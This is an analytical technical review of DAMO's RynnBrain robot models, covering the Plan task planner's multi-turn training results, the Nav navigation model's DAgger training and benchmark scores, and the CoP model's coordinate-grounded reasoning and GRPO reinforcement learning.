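| Object Classification | Sort the fruit and put each type in a row | The same, with the rows on either side of a mug | As medium, but leave the fruit in the bowl alone |
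| Desk Organization | Put thin pens in the holder, line up the thick red and black pens in that order, and leave no rubbish | The same with a blue pen at the end of the line, and no used paper cups left either | Same wording as medium |
| Distribute Tableware | Share out the tableware among three people | The same, with each person's cup on the right | As medium, but for four people |
| Table Bussing | Two forks, two pens, one plate, one pen holder | Two forks, two pens, two plates, two cups, one pen holder | As medium, plus a piece of rubbish and a bin |

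Table Bussing was the only task missing from the fine-tuning data, but most of its objects appear in tasks that were included. Pens, a pen holder and rubbish appear in Desk Organization, and cups appear in Distribute Tableware.

The Table Bussing instruction, unlike those for the other tasks, sets no rules about order or position, so the difficulty comes from the number of objects. If the pen holder and the bin stay where they are, the robot has five objects to move at the easy level, eight at medium and nine at hard. At two steps per object, that makes 10, 16 and 18 steps.

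The medium and hard Desk Organization tasks have identical instructions, even though Dang and colleagues say that both the scene and the instruction become more complex at each level. Either the two tasks differed only in what was on the desk, or the appendix contains a copying error.

### What the record of earlier steps added

The table compares the Task Progress of both sizes of Plan with that of the versions Dang and colleagues trained on single-turn examples.

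| Task | Level | 8B, single-turn | 30B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Classification | Easy | 72 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| | Medium | 20 | 30 | 100 | 91 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 75 | 62 |
| Desk Organization | Easy | 60 | 58 | 100 | 84 |
| | Medium | 0 | 10 | 41 | 92 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 55 | 75 |
| Distribute Tableware | Easy | 34 | 28 | 92 | 95 |
| | Medium | 0 | 0 | 61 | 62 |
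| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 78 | 75 |
| Table Bussing | Easy | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| | Medium | 0 | 0 | 71 | 90 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Multi-turn training gave the higher score in all 24 comparisons. It raised the average score across the twelve settings from 23 to 75 for the 8B model and from 25 to 84 for the 30B model. Without it, the 30B model scored less than two points higher than the 8B model, so for these tasks the form of the training data mattered far more than model size.

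This is the best-controlled comparison in the test, because the models have the same size and the same RynnBrain pretraining. The record mattered least in easy Table Bussing, where the single-turn models scored 90 and 95, as expected when the current image shows what is left to clear.

Both single-turn models scored 0 on medium Table Bussing, though by the same reasoning they should have managed at least part of it, since it adds only a plate and two cups. On the first turn there is no record yet, so single-turn and multi-turn models have the same information. If picking up an object counts as a subtask, a score of 0 means the single-turn models got even the first step wrong in all five attempts, which the missing record can't explain. The missing record could explain the zeros if a subtask counts only once the object is in its place. A model might, for example, keep telling the person to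 pick up a cup that is already in the gripper.

Dang and colleagues don't say how they counted subtasks in this test. They also don't give the number of single-turn samples or the training settings, so some of the gap may come from less effective training. The results strongly support training on whole dialogues, but they don't show that memory accounts for all 50 or 60 points.

### Two model sizes and five attempts

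Each score is the average of five attempts, so one bad attempt can lower it by up to 20 points. Most differences between the 8B and 30B versions of Plan are no larger than that.

The 8B model scored higher at all three levels of Object Classification, by 15, 9 and 13 points. A single attempt that stalled a quarter of the way through would be enough to produce the 15-point gap. In Distribute Tableware, the two sizes' scores never differed by more than three points.

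The two models' scores differ by more than 20 points in only two cases, and the 30B model is ahead in both: 92 against 41 on medium Desk Organization, and 100 against 30 on hard Table Bussing. On hard Table Bussing, the 30B model completed every subtask in all five attempts, while the 8B model can have done so in at most one. On the three tasks in the fine-tuning data, the 30B model averaged 80 and the 8B model 78, so most of the 30B model's overall lead comes from the task that was not in that data.

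Dang and colleagues conclude that the larger model has an "emergent capacity" to handle complex, unseen constraints. The scores suggest that it copes better with a long, unfamiliar job, but that job, "Bus the table", contains no constraints. The smaller model did slightly better on hard Object Classification, the task with the most explicit prohibition.

Some scores also rise with difficulty. The 8B model scored 41 on medium Desk Organization and 55 on hard, although the printed instructions are the same for both levels. The result of a single attempt could account for that difference too. In Distribute Tableware, both models did better at the hard level than at medium, by 17 and 13 points, which is harder to explain by chance. Perhaps the medium scene was awkward in some way, and the three levels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

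Five attempts may also be less informative than they sound. Dang and colleagues generally turned off random sampling when the models generated text, so the same images and instruction should produce the same step. The attempts could differ only if the scene or the person's movements did. If the objects started in nearly the same places each time, the five attempts were closer to one test repeated than to five separate tests. Dang and colleagues don't say whether they rearranged the objects or how much the scores varied.

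Each model's results come from 60 attempts in total. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test for RynnBrain 1.1. They evaluated its base models on question answering and localisation, and its new VLA on robots.

### The lead over Gemini and Qwen3-VL

Dang and colleagues also compared Plan with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Qwen3-VL-30B. Plan-30B scored higher than both in every setting except medium Distribute Tableware, where Gemini did better. Plan-30B's lead was largest on the hard tasks. On hard Desk Organization, it scored 75 and the other two scored close to 0. On hard Table Bussing, it scored 100, Gemini about 60 and Qwen3-VL less than 10. Plan-8B often beat the much larger Qwen3-VL on easy and medium tasks.

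These results show that Plan was the better choice for these tasks among the models as tested, but they don't show why. Dang and colleagues never say that Gemini or Qwen3-VL was trained on Plan's demonstrations, whereas they clearly state that they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on the same data as RynnBrain for their tests of navigation and robot arm controllers. The other planners therefore probably had only the instruction and the images to work from.

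That is a real handicap on the three tasks Plan was trained on. An instruction to share out tableware among three people doesn't specify where the people sit or what a finished place setting looks like, both of which a demonstration shows. Table Bussing is a fairer test because no model had demonstrations of it, but Plan had been trained on step-by-step dialogues with similar objects.

It is also unclear whether Gemini and Qwen3-VL were given their own earlier steps. The appendix includes prompts for the other benchmarks but none for this comparison. Since the single-turn versions of Plan did so badly, a general model without its earlier steps might fail for the same reason.

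The single-turn results show that RynnBrain's pretraining was not enough on its own to produce the lead over Gemini. The single-turn 30B model had that pretraining but scored 0 on hard Table Bussing, where Gemini scored about 60. To measure what the pretraining contributed, Dang and colleagues would have had to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-30B on the same 300 dialogues and test it on the same tasks.

### A test outside DAMO

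Dao and colleagues, from Stanford, the University of Waterloo and NVIDIA, tested Plan-8B in a study of when a robot's planner should spend more time reasoning. They used VLABench, a benchmark of manipulation tasks with instructions such as sorting the books on a shelf so that a library looks tidy.

In the part of VLABench they used, nothing moves. The model receives the instruction and images with the objects already marked, and writes the whole sequence of skills at once. A program then compares the sequence with a correct one, including which steps depend on which. Most models answered about 4,500 of these tasks, and the standard error of the overall scores is at most about half a point. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100, including those for the category labelled "Complex".

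| Model | Overall | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 54.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 48.0 | 38.6 |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | 47.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 21.0 | 7.1 |

Plan scored more than twice as high as its base model. This is better evidence than DAMO's Table Bussing result that the fine-tuning transfers, because the tasks, images and answer format all differed from those in the demonstrations.

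However, the base model scored ten points below Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model DAMO had started from. So on this test, RynnBrain's pretraining made planning worse, and the fine-tuning more than made up for it. Dao and colleagues don't explain the drop. The base model may have become worse at writing a long list of steps in a prescribed format, in which case part of Plan's gain would come from producing a usable answer rather than better planning. Dao and colleagues did adapt their scoring program to read different models' output, which should have reduced this problem.

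Overall, Plan matched Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general model with half as many parameters and no robot-specific fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL does not improve steadily with size on this benchmark, and its 8B version did unusually badly, so comparing Plan with that version alone would overstate Plan's relative performance. Plan did relatively better on the complex tasks, where only the Gemini models and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored higher. It scored 0 on the physics tasks, but most of the other models, including Gemini, scored below 10.

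DAMO had trained Plan to work step by step, which it couldn't do in this benchmark, and Dao and colleagues tested only the 8B version. Their results therefore don't contradict DAMO's, but Gemini 3 Flash's 16-point lead fits the view that much of Plan's advantage over Gemini in DAMO's test came from the demonstrations.

Dao and colleagues took advantage of Plan's speed by combining it with a slower model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. On a set of 900 tasks, Plan took 1.7 seconds per plan and scored 45.3, while GLM-4.1V-Thinking took 45.1 seconds and scored 54.0. They then trained a small program to choose between the two models based on the instruction and the first image. The combination scored 54.3, about the same as GLM-4.1V-Thinking alone, and averaged 27.5 seconds per plan, about 40 per cent less time.

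## How does RynnBrain-Nav choose its moves, and how often does it arrive?

RynnBrain-Nav takes a written route and pictures from one colour camera, and outputs one move at a time. In DAMO's tests, it reached the goal on 58.6 per cent of the routes in one public benchmark and 56.1 per cent in another. The best models from later in 2026 reach the goal more than 75 per cent of the time.

### The task and the four moves

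Both benchmarks run in Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. The robot starts with a written instruction and has to find a goal without a map or knowledge of the goal's position. The test buildings don't appear in the training data. Nav uses only the camera, while some competing models also use depth sensors, a measure of distance travelled or a view in all directions.

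The benchmarks are Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-Across-Room (RxR), in versions that let the robot stand anywhere on the floor instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. Routes average 10 metres in R2R and 15 metres in RxR (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *StreamVLN*). R2R instructions are in English. RxR also has instructions in Hindi and Telugu, but some teams test only on the English ones.

Dang and colleagues set Nav's forward move at 30 centimetres and its turns at 15 degrees. The usual forward move on these benchmarks is 25 centimetres, and two later projects, *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026), use that distance. Dang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the 30 may be a mistake in their report. If Nav did learn from 25-centimetre moves, a robot that drives 30 goes a fifth too far each time. The model may correct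 for this when it sees the next picture, but anyone putting Nav on a robot should check which distance the released code uses.

Turn angles aren't fully standard either. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of general models on robot tasks, gives 30-degree turns for RxR, whereas Hong's and Dao's teams use 15 degrees on both benchmarks.

### Pictures and moves in one sequence

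Dang and colleagues took the form of Nav's input from StreamVLN. A journey becomes one long sequence in which pictures and moves alternate:

o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ

Here o₀ is the first picture and a₀ is the first move. As in Plan's dialogues, the model predicts each output from the instruction and everything before it in the sequence. The history matters because the latest picture rarely shows how far along the route the robot is. If the instruction is to take the second door on the left, the model needs the earlier pictures to work out whether the robot has already passed the first.

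The format also saves computation. If the software stores the intermediate results for the earlier part of the sequence, the model only has to process the new picture. Wei and colleagues say this cuts input processing time by more than 99 per cent. The stored results take up more memory as the journey goes on, so StreamVLN keeps only the most recent exchanges in full, along with a reduced set of tokens from older pictures.

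Dang and colleagues don't describe a memory of this kind for Nav, although its input limit suggests it needs one. The training routes that Dao, Pham and colleagues used, from R2R and the English part of RxR, average about 100 moves. With one 300-token picture per move, an average route would take about 30,000 tokens, nearly twice Nav's limit. On long routes, Nav presumably has to use smaller pictures, leave some out or produce several moves per picture.

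Later experiments raise doubts about the format. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on R2R in two ways. With the full alternating sequence, the model succeeded on 35.7 per cent of routes. It succeeded on 53.6 per cent when the software instead built a new input for each decision from the instruction and a small selection of pictures. A version of the second method that kept every picture still reached 51.9 per cent, so the number of pictures can't explain much of the gap.

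The earlier moves may be part of the problem. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), the report on a navigation model from the French company Mistral, describes a way of hiding them during training, because the model would otherwise rely heavily on the previous correct moves to predict the next one. That works badly once the previous moves are the model's own and some of them are wrong.

A continuous sequence can still work, though. Dao, Pham and colleagues got 52.4 per cent on R2R using a continuous sequence with limited memory, compared with 46.5 per cent for a model that received a fresh selection of pictures at each step. The two models came from separate code bases, so other differences may have contributed. Nav reached 50.6 per cent before the extra training described below, with far more data than Hong and colleagues used in their comparison.

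### The training data

The base model had not been trained on navigation moves, so Nav needed much more new data than Plan did. Dang and colleagues used the Habitat simulator to produce 450,000 clips of correct journeys through 60 scanned buildings, with routes from R2R, its extension R2R-EnvDrop, and RxR. For variety, they added another 300,000 samples from part of ScaleVLN, a much larger collection of generated routes.

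These are the same quantities and sources as in StreamVLN, whose ScaleVLN samples covered 700 scanned scenes. Wei and colleagues also mixed in 478,000 general samples, such as questions about videos, to preserve their model's broader abilities. Dang and colleagues list no such samples for Nav, which could affect how it handles unusual instructions. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), on a later model from Alibaba's Qwen team, warns that a model trained only on journeys can end up merely reacting with sequences of moves.

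Training updated all of Nav's weights. The peak learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model and the projector, ten times the rate used in the 8B model's pretraining. The rate for the vision encoder, which processes images, stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the encoder probably changed less. With 256 samples per update, one pass through the 750,000 samples takes about 2,900 updates.

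### DAgger: learning from its own mistakes

A model trained only on an expert's correct journeys has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. If it misses the kitchen door and ends up facing a wall at the end of the corridor, it may make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in its training data.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, fills this gap in four steps:

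1. The trained model steers the virtual robot along training routes and makes its usual mistakes.
2. An expert program works out the correct next move from the positions the robot reaches. In StreamVLN, this program has access to the building's layout and the goal, and follows the shortest path.
3. The researchers add the new pictures and correct moves to the original data and retrain the model.
4. The retrained model steers the robot again, and the process repeats.

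In the example, the picture of the wall now comes with the move "left" or "right", which starts the route back to the kitchen door.

Dang and colleagues collected new journeys in the R2R, RxR and EnvDrop environments. Nav's success rate on R2R rose from 50.6 to 56.4 per cent after the first round and to 58.5 after the second. A third round added very little, which fits the 58.6 per cent in their main results. Hong and colleagues saw similar gains of 7.5 points on R2R and 8.1 on RxR.

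The choice of training labels affects how often a navigation model arrives. Dao, Pham and colleagues let their model steer and had an expert take over after clear failures. Of the recorded moves, 31 per cent were mistakes the model made before the expert stepped in. Training on the moves as they happened did not raise the success rate, because the model learned to repeat its mistakes. Replacing every label with the expert's move raised the rate by 6.8 points. Dang and colleagues don't describe their labelling in this detail.

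### How the benchmarks score a journey

Suppose a robot is told to go straight down a corridor and stop beside a fridge 10 metres away. In two attempts, A and B, it turns into a side room after 4 metres, goes in 2.25 metres, comes back out and continues down the corridor. In attempt A, it stops 2 metres before the fridge, after travelling 12.5 metres. In attempt B, it drives past the fridge and stops 4 metres beyond it, after travelling 18.5 metres.

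| Measure | What it measures | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | Walking distance from the final position to the goal | 2 m | 4 m |
| Success | Whether the robot stopped within 3 metres of the goal | Yes | No |
| Oracle success | Whether it came within 3 metres of the goal at any point | Yes | Yes |
| SPL (success weighted by path length) | For a success, the shortest distance divided by the distance travelled; otherwise 0 | 10 ÷ 12.5 = 80% | 0% |
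| nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping) | How closely the path matches the described route | 79% | 63% |

To calculate nDTW, software matches points on the robot's path with points on the described route, in order, and adds up the distances between them. With a point every 2 metres, the route to the fridge has six points. In attempt A, the far end of the detour is 2.25 metres from the route, and the last point of the route is 2 metres from where the robot stopped. The total is 4.25 metres, and the score is:

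nDTW = exp(−4.25 ÷ (6 × 3)) = 0.79

The 3 is the success distance in metres. The extra distance beyond the fridge lowers attempt B's score, but not to zero, because nDTW rewards following the route even when the robot stops in the wrong place.

The benchmark scores are averages over all routes. SPL divided by the success rate therefore gives the average efficiency of the successful journeys.

### Nav and StreamVLN compared

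The table shows the scores Dang and colleagues report for Nav and StreamVLN. Both models use one camera and were trained on routes from the same main sources.

| Measure | R2R: Nav | R2R: StreamVLN | RxR: Nav | RxR: StreamVLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.6 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| Oracle success | 71.6 | 64.2 | – | – |
| SPL | 49.6 | 51.9 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Navigation error (m) | 4.92 | 4.98 | 6.20 | 6.22 |
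| nDTW | – | – | 59.6 | 61.9 |

Nav arrives slightly more often than StreamVLN on R2R but takes longer routes. In Nav's successful journeys, the shortest path was on average 85 per cent as long as the path it took, compared with 91 per cent for StreamVLN. Nav's 1.7-point lead in success rate could be chance, because the R2R test has 1,839 routes, which gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.2 points.

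On RxR, Nav has a clearer lead in success rate, but its lower nDTW means it followed the described route less closely. RxR routes are often not the shortest way to the goal, so a model can arrive by a shortcut that ignores part of the instruction. This may not matter for a delivery robot, unless the instruction specified the longer route for a reason.

Wei and colleagues have since revised their results table, which now gives StreamVLN a success rate of 56.4 on R2R and 54.4 on RxR. This widens Nav's lead on R2R to 2.2 points and cuts it on RxR to 1.7. StreamVLN's navigation error on RxR falls to 5.65 metres, clearly better than Nav's 6.20.

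The text of DAMO's technical report also overstates some of Nav's results. According to the text, Nav has the lowest navigation error on both benchmarks, but in the report's own table the older model ETPNav has lower errors, at 4.71 metres on R2R and 5.64 metres on RxR. The text puts Nav's RxR error at 4.92 metres, which is its R2R figure. It also ranks Nav's SPL on R2R second, although StreamVLN and ScaleVLN both score higher. Nav does have the lowest errors and the second-best R2R SPL among the single-camera models in the table. That group excludes ETPNav and ScaleVLN, which use depth sensors and a view in all directions.

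Dang and colleagues call Nav's results state of the art, but their table omits some strong competitors. Hong and colleagues list CorrectNav, a single-camera model published in the 2026 AAAI proceedings, at 65.1 per cent on R2R and 69.3 on RxR.

### Trouble with stopping

On 13 per cent of R2R routes, Nav came within 3 metres of the goal and still failed. StreamVLN did so on about 7 per cent. Dang and colleagues conclude that Nav is good at finding the general area but imprecise at stopping. If it had stopped in time on those routes, it would have succeeded on 71.6 per cent of all R2R routes.

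Vague instructions probably cause some of these failures. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions for failed journeys tended to describe the stopping point less precisely. But StreamVLN was tested on the same R2R instructions, so vagueness doesn't explain why Nav's gap is almost twice as large as StreamVLN's.

DAgger may have contributed. When Dao, Pham and colleagues collected their DAgger data, the expert overruled the model's attempts to stop until the robot was very close to the goal, so the recordings contained many examples of the robot driving on when it was already close enough. Training on these moves raised oracle success from 58.0 to 70.3 per cent but did not raise success, a pattern much like Nav's. The team corrected this by ending each recording at the model's first attempt to stop near the goal and labelling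 that move as correct.

Dang and colleagues don't say whether their expert overruled stops in this way, and they don't report oracle success before DAgger. Comparing the two figures after each round would show whether the gap was there from the start.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries whole journeys and receives a reward based on the result, can address stopping more directly. Mistral's reward rises as the robot finishes closer to the goal but levels off at 2 metres, so the model gains nothing by driving any closer. Robostral Navigate's oracle success is 81.3 per cent and its success rate is 77.4 per cent, a gap of about 4 points.

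### What RynnBrain's pretraining added

To measure the value of their pretraining, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL models on the same navigation data, without repeated rounds of DAgger, and tested them on R2R. RynnBrain did better at every size. At 2B, its success rate was 7.2 points higher and its SPL 7.6 points higher. Since the navigation data was the same, this is good evidence that practice with distances, directions and positions helps a model learn to navigate.

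The 30B-A3B model, a mixture of experts, did no better than the 8B model, at least early in training. Dang and colleagues suggest that this design may not suit navigation well, or may need a different training method. The 30B model also uses fewer parameters for each token than the 8B model.

The training method can matter more than the starting model. Hong and colleagues used demonstrations and DAgger to train the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no RynnBrain pretraining. It reached 64.2 per cent on both benchmarks, 5.6 points above Nav on R2R and 8.1 on RxR. For each decision, their model received a short selection of pictures and produced several moves at once. In a separate test with the 4B model, producing several moves at once raised success on R2R from 45.6 to 53.6 per cent. RynnBrain might do better with this method, but neither team tested that combination.

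### The benchmarks in late 2026

The table compares Nav with later or more capable models on routes in unfamiliar buildings. The ABot-N0 and Qwen-RobotNav scores come from the comparison in *Robostral Navigate*.

| Model | Date | Input | R2R success | RxR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | February 2026 | One camera | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| ABot-N0 | February 2026 | Several cameras or other sensors | 66.4 | 69.3 |
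| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | One camera | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | Several cameras | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Robostral Navigate (8B) | July 2026 | One camera | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| SimpleVLN (9B) | October 2026 | One camera | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| GlanceNav (4B) | November 2026 | One camera | 71.9 | 73.6 |

Two of these models come from other parts of Alibaba. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes a model from the group's mapping business, Amap, that handles five kinds of navigation, including following a person. Qwen-RobotNav starts from Qwen3-VL, as RynnBrain does, but was trained on 15.6 million samples. Even with one camera, it scores 7 points higher than Nav on R2R and 17 points higher on RxR.

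The scores are not perfectly comparable, because Nav had to produce every move itself, while Robostral Navigate outputs a destination and Habitat's route-finding software took the robot there in these tests. The results also can no longer be checked against a hidden test. The official server closed in January 2026, according to *PoseVLN* (2026), and its organisers now recommend the public set of routes that all these teams use. Developers can therefore compare versions of a model on the same routes they later use to report its scores.

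Some higher scores come from easier or smaller tests. Wang and colleagues report 81.1 per cent on R2R, but their model also receives the location of the goal. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81.0 per cent on a sample of 100 RxR routes, so the standard error is about 4 points.

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress. Hong and colleagues gave their model a reward of 1 for a successful journey and 0 for any other. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised success on R2R from 64.2 to 74.4 per cent, and success on RxR reached 76.4 per cent. Dao, Pham and colleagues gained 8.2 points on R2R by training on only 1,000 instructions for 12.5 hours on two graphics processors. Dang and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning for Nav, but its weights are public, so another team could try adding it. The large gap between Nav's oracle success and success suggests room for improvement.

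Several newer models also produce a different kind of output from Nav's four moves. Qwen-RobotNav predicts eight positions along the path ahead. Robostral Navigate usually marks a place in the current picture for the robot to reach. *ABot-N1* (2026), the report on Amap's July successor to ABot-N0, describes a similar system in which a slower model reasons in words and marks a target in the picture, and a faster one steers towards it. Nav's moves make no direct use of the base model's skill at marking places.

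Nav does not appear in the comparison tables of *Robostral Navigate*, *SimpleVLN* or *GlanceNav*, so the evidence for its performance comes from DAMO. The closest outside test is of StreamVLN, in which Wang and colleagues added disturbances to the simulator's clean pictures to imitate a moving robot. StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.0 to 35.3 per cent with motion blur and to 20.1 per cent with a swaying view. It fell much less with changes in lighting or camera height. Nav was trained on similar simulated pictures, and Dang and colleagues report no test of it with blur or sway.

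## How does RynnBrain-CoP reason with points and boxes, and how was it trained?

DAMO taught RynnBrain-CoP to reason with coordinates in two training stages. First, the model learned to reproduce example reasoning that a larger model had drafted and people had corrected. Then it generated its own answers and received rewards based on how well the final points or path matched a reference.

### Reasoning tied to places

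A model that reasons only in words can write several sensible sentences about "the second drawer" without identifying which drawer in the picture that is. Dang and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reasoning models. They also reject the approach of models that zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning, because they think it works only for narrow tasks, and that of models that generate imagined pictures, because these can contain things that aren't in the room.

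In chain-of-point reasoning, the model refers back to frames the camera recorded. After naming an object or area, it gives the frame number and coordinates in the base model's tag format, using a box for an object and a set of points for an area.

*Point-RFT* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already used visually grounded reasoning to understand documents, and also trained its model in two stages. Unlike Point-RFT, CoP works with video, so it must also specify the frame for each place.

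With Q for the question, V for the frames and A for the answer, the base model estimates P(A | Q, V) directly. CoP first generates the reasoning, R:

P(R, A | Q, V) = P(R | Q, V) × P(A | Q, V, R)

When CoP generates the final point, its input includes the boxes and points it has already written. A correct box narrows down where the final point should go, but a box around the wrong object makes a wrong answer more likely.

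### The pillow example

One example in the technical report's appendix starts with the instruction "Lift the patterned pillow on the far left of the sofa." The input is a video, and every location given in the reasoning and the answer is in frame 7.

| Step | Type of place | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sofa | Area | (940, 939), (559, 612), (806, 808), (530, 681) |
| Look for patterned pillows on it, and find two | Object | (213, 185), (480, 489) |
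| Choose the pillow on the far left | Object | (213, 185), (480, 489) |
| Decide how to lift it: a soft object is best held by its main body | None | None |
| Answer with a point on the pillow | Affordance | (347, 369) |

The final answer, with the punctuation made uniform, is:

`<affordance> <frame 7>: (347, 369) </affordance>`

The box's centre is at about (347, 337), so the answer lies on the pillow's vertical centre line, slightly below the middle. That fits the decision to hold the pillow by its main body rather than a corner.

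The model repeats the coordinates each time its reasoning refers to the sofa or the pillow, so about a hundred words of reasoning include six sets of coordinates for only two places. The second step refers to two patterned pillows but includes only one box, which already marks the left-hand pillow that the model chooses later in the text.

The model can also combine places from different frames in its reasoning. In a second example, the robot has to move black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack. The model marks the chopsticks in frame 2 and the rack in frame 5, where the rack's points are between 736 and 934 on the horizontal scale. A trajectory has to fit in a single frame, and this one is in frame 2, ending at (501, 465). The model therefore has to work out where the path should end in frame 2, rather than copy the rack's coordinates from frame 5.

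### How the team made the example reasoning

Dang and colleagues started from the base model's localisation data for areas, affordance points and trajectories. These samples already had questions and answers but no reasoning, which the team added in four steps:

1. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model than CoP, received the instruction and the frames and drafted the reasoning. It put square brackets around each object or area that might need coordinates.
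2. An in-house model used the text to label each bracketed item as an object or an area.
3. People reviewed the reasoning and the labels. For each item, they chose the clearest relevant frame, then drew a box around an object or placed several points in an area.
4. The team inserted the coordinates into the text after each item.

The large model wrote most of the text, and people supplied the positions. Whether something is labelled an object or an area depends on the context. In the pillow example the sofa is an area, presumably because the model searches there, but it could be an object if the task involved moving it.

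Dang and colleagues don't mention giving Qwen3-VL-235B the correct answer along with the instruction. If the model didn't have the answer, its draft could have led to a different pillow from the one marked in the data, and the reviewers would have had to notice the mismatch.

The team also doesn't give the size of the finished dataset. The base model's training data included about 18,000 video samples that people had marked for these three tasks. If the team added reasoning to all of them and used nothing else, one pass through the data would take about 140 weight updates.

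For RynnBrain 1.1, Li and colleagues moved reasoning into the general training. They added a dataset called RynnBrain-Thinking to the pretraining mixture to match Qwen3.5's reasoning style.

### Training settings and the limit on video

Both stages use the same maximum sequence length and batch size. Dang and colleagues updated all the weights in the first stage, as they did when training Nav.

| Setting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
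|---|---|---|
| Starting model | RynnBrain-8B | The fine-tuned model |
| Highest learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model and projector, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the vision encoder | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Answers generated per question | None | 5 |

For the supervised stage, Dang and colleagues took two frames per second from each video, up to 2,048 frames, or 17 minutes. That many frames wouldn't fit at a useful size within the 16,384-token limit, since each would get only eight tokens, with none left for the question or the reasoning. At 640 by 480 pixels, each frame takes 300 tokens, so the limit allows only 54 frames, or 27 seconds of video.

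The token limit is a little less restrictive if the software passes the frames to the model as a video, because Qwen3-VL then encodes them in pairs, according to *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026). Each pair would get 16 tokens, still only enough for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, in which a drawer handle might be a few pixels wide. At 640 by 480 pixels, just under a minute of video would fit.

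Pairing frames makes it harder for a model to name a particular one. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* shows that Qwen3-VL processes the two frames of a pair with nearly identical filters and adds the results, which removes much of the difference between the frames. Encoding every frame separately raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 2.4 points but used twice as many tokens.

The underlying Qwen3-VL architecture can handle far more, up to 256,000 tokens according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, so DAMO chose the lower limit for training. Nav has the same limits on frames and tokens, which suggests the team reused a standard configuration. For a long video, the software must shrink the frames or leave some out. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* found that shrinking frames works at least as well as leaving some out for Qwen's models, but that may not hold when the model has to point to a small handle.

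### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't account for how far off a coordinate is. It also trains the model to copy one particular piece of reasoning, although other reasoning might lead to the same answer. In the second stage, CoP instead generated its own reasoning and answers, and a program scored the answers with fixed formulas.

Dang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The model generates several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the model's answers, which saves memory.

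GRPO adjusts the weights, θ, to maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

E is the average over questions and generated answers. The other terms are:

- **G** is the number of answers to each question, which is five for CoP.
- **ρᵢ** is the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. A value of 1.1 means the answer has become 10 per cent more probable.
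- **Aᵢ** is the advantage, which measures how good answer i is compared with the rest of its group.
- **clip** keeps ρᵢ between a lower and an upper limit, so that one group of answers can't change the model too much.
- **D_KL** measures how far the model's output probabilities (π_θ) have moved from those of a reference model (π_ref), usually the one from the start of this stage. The factor β, set to 0.02, determines how heavily this counts.

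With rᵢ for the reward of answer i, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Suppose the five answers to one question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.28, so the standard deviation is √(0.28 ÷ 5), or about 0.237.

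| Answer | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.42 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.69 |

Training makes the first three answers more probable and the last two less probable, with the strongest adjustment to the fifth. An answer with a reward of 0.5 becomes less probable here, but it would become more probable in a group where the others scored 0.2.

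If all five answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and training on that question doesn't favour any of them. But tiny differences in reward can produce large advantages. With rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the best answer gets an advantage of 1.58, which is higher than that of the best answer in the table, even though the five answers are almost equally good.

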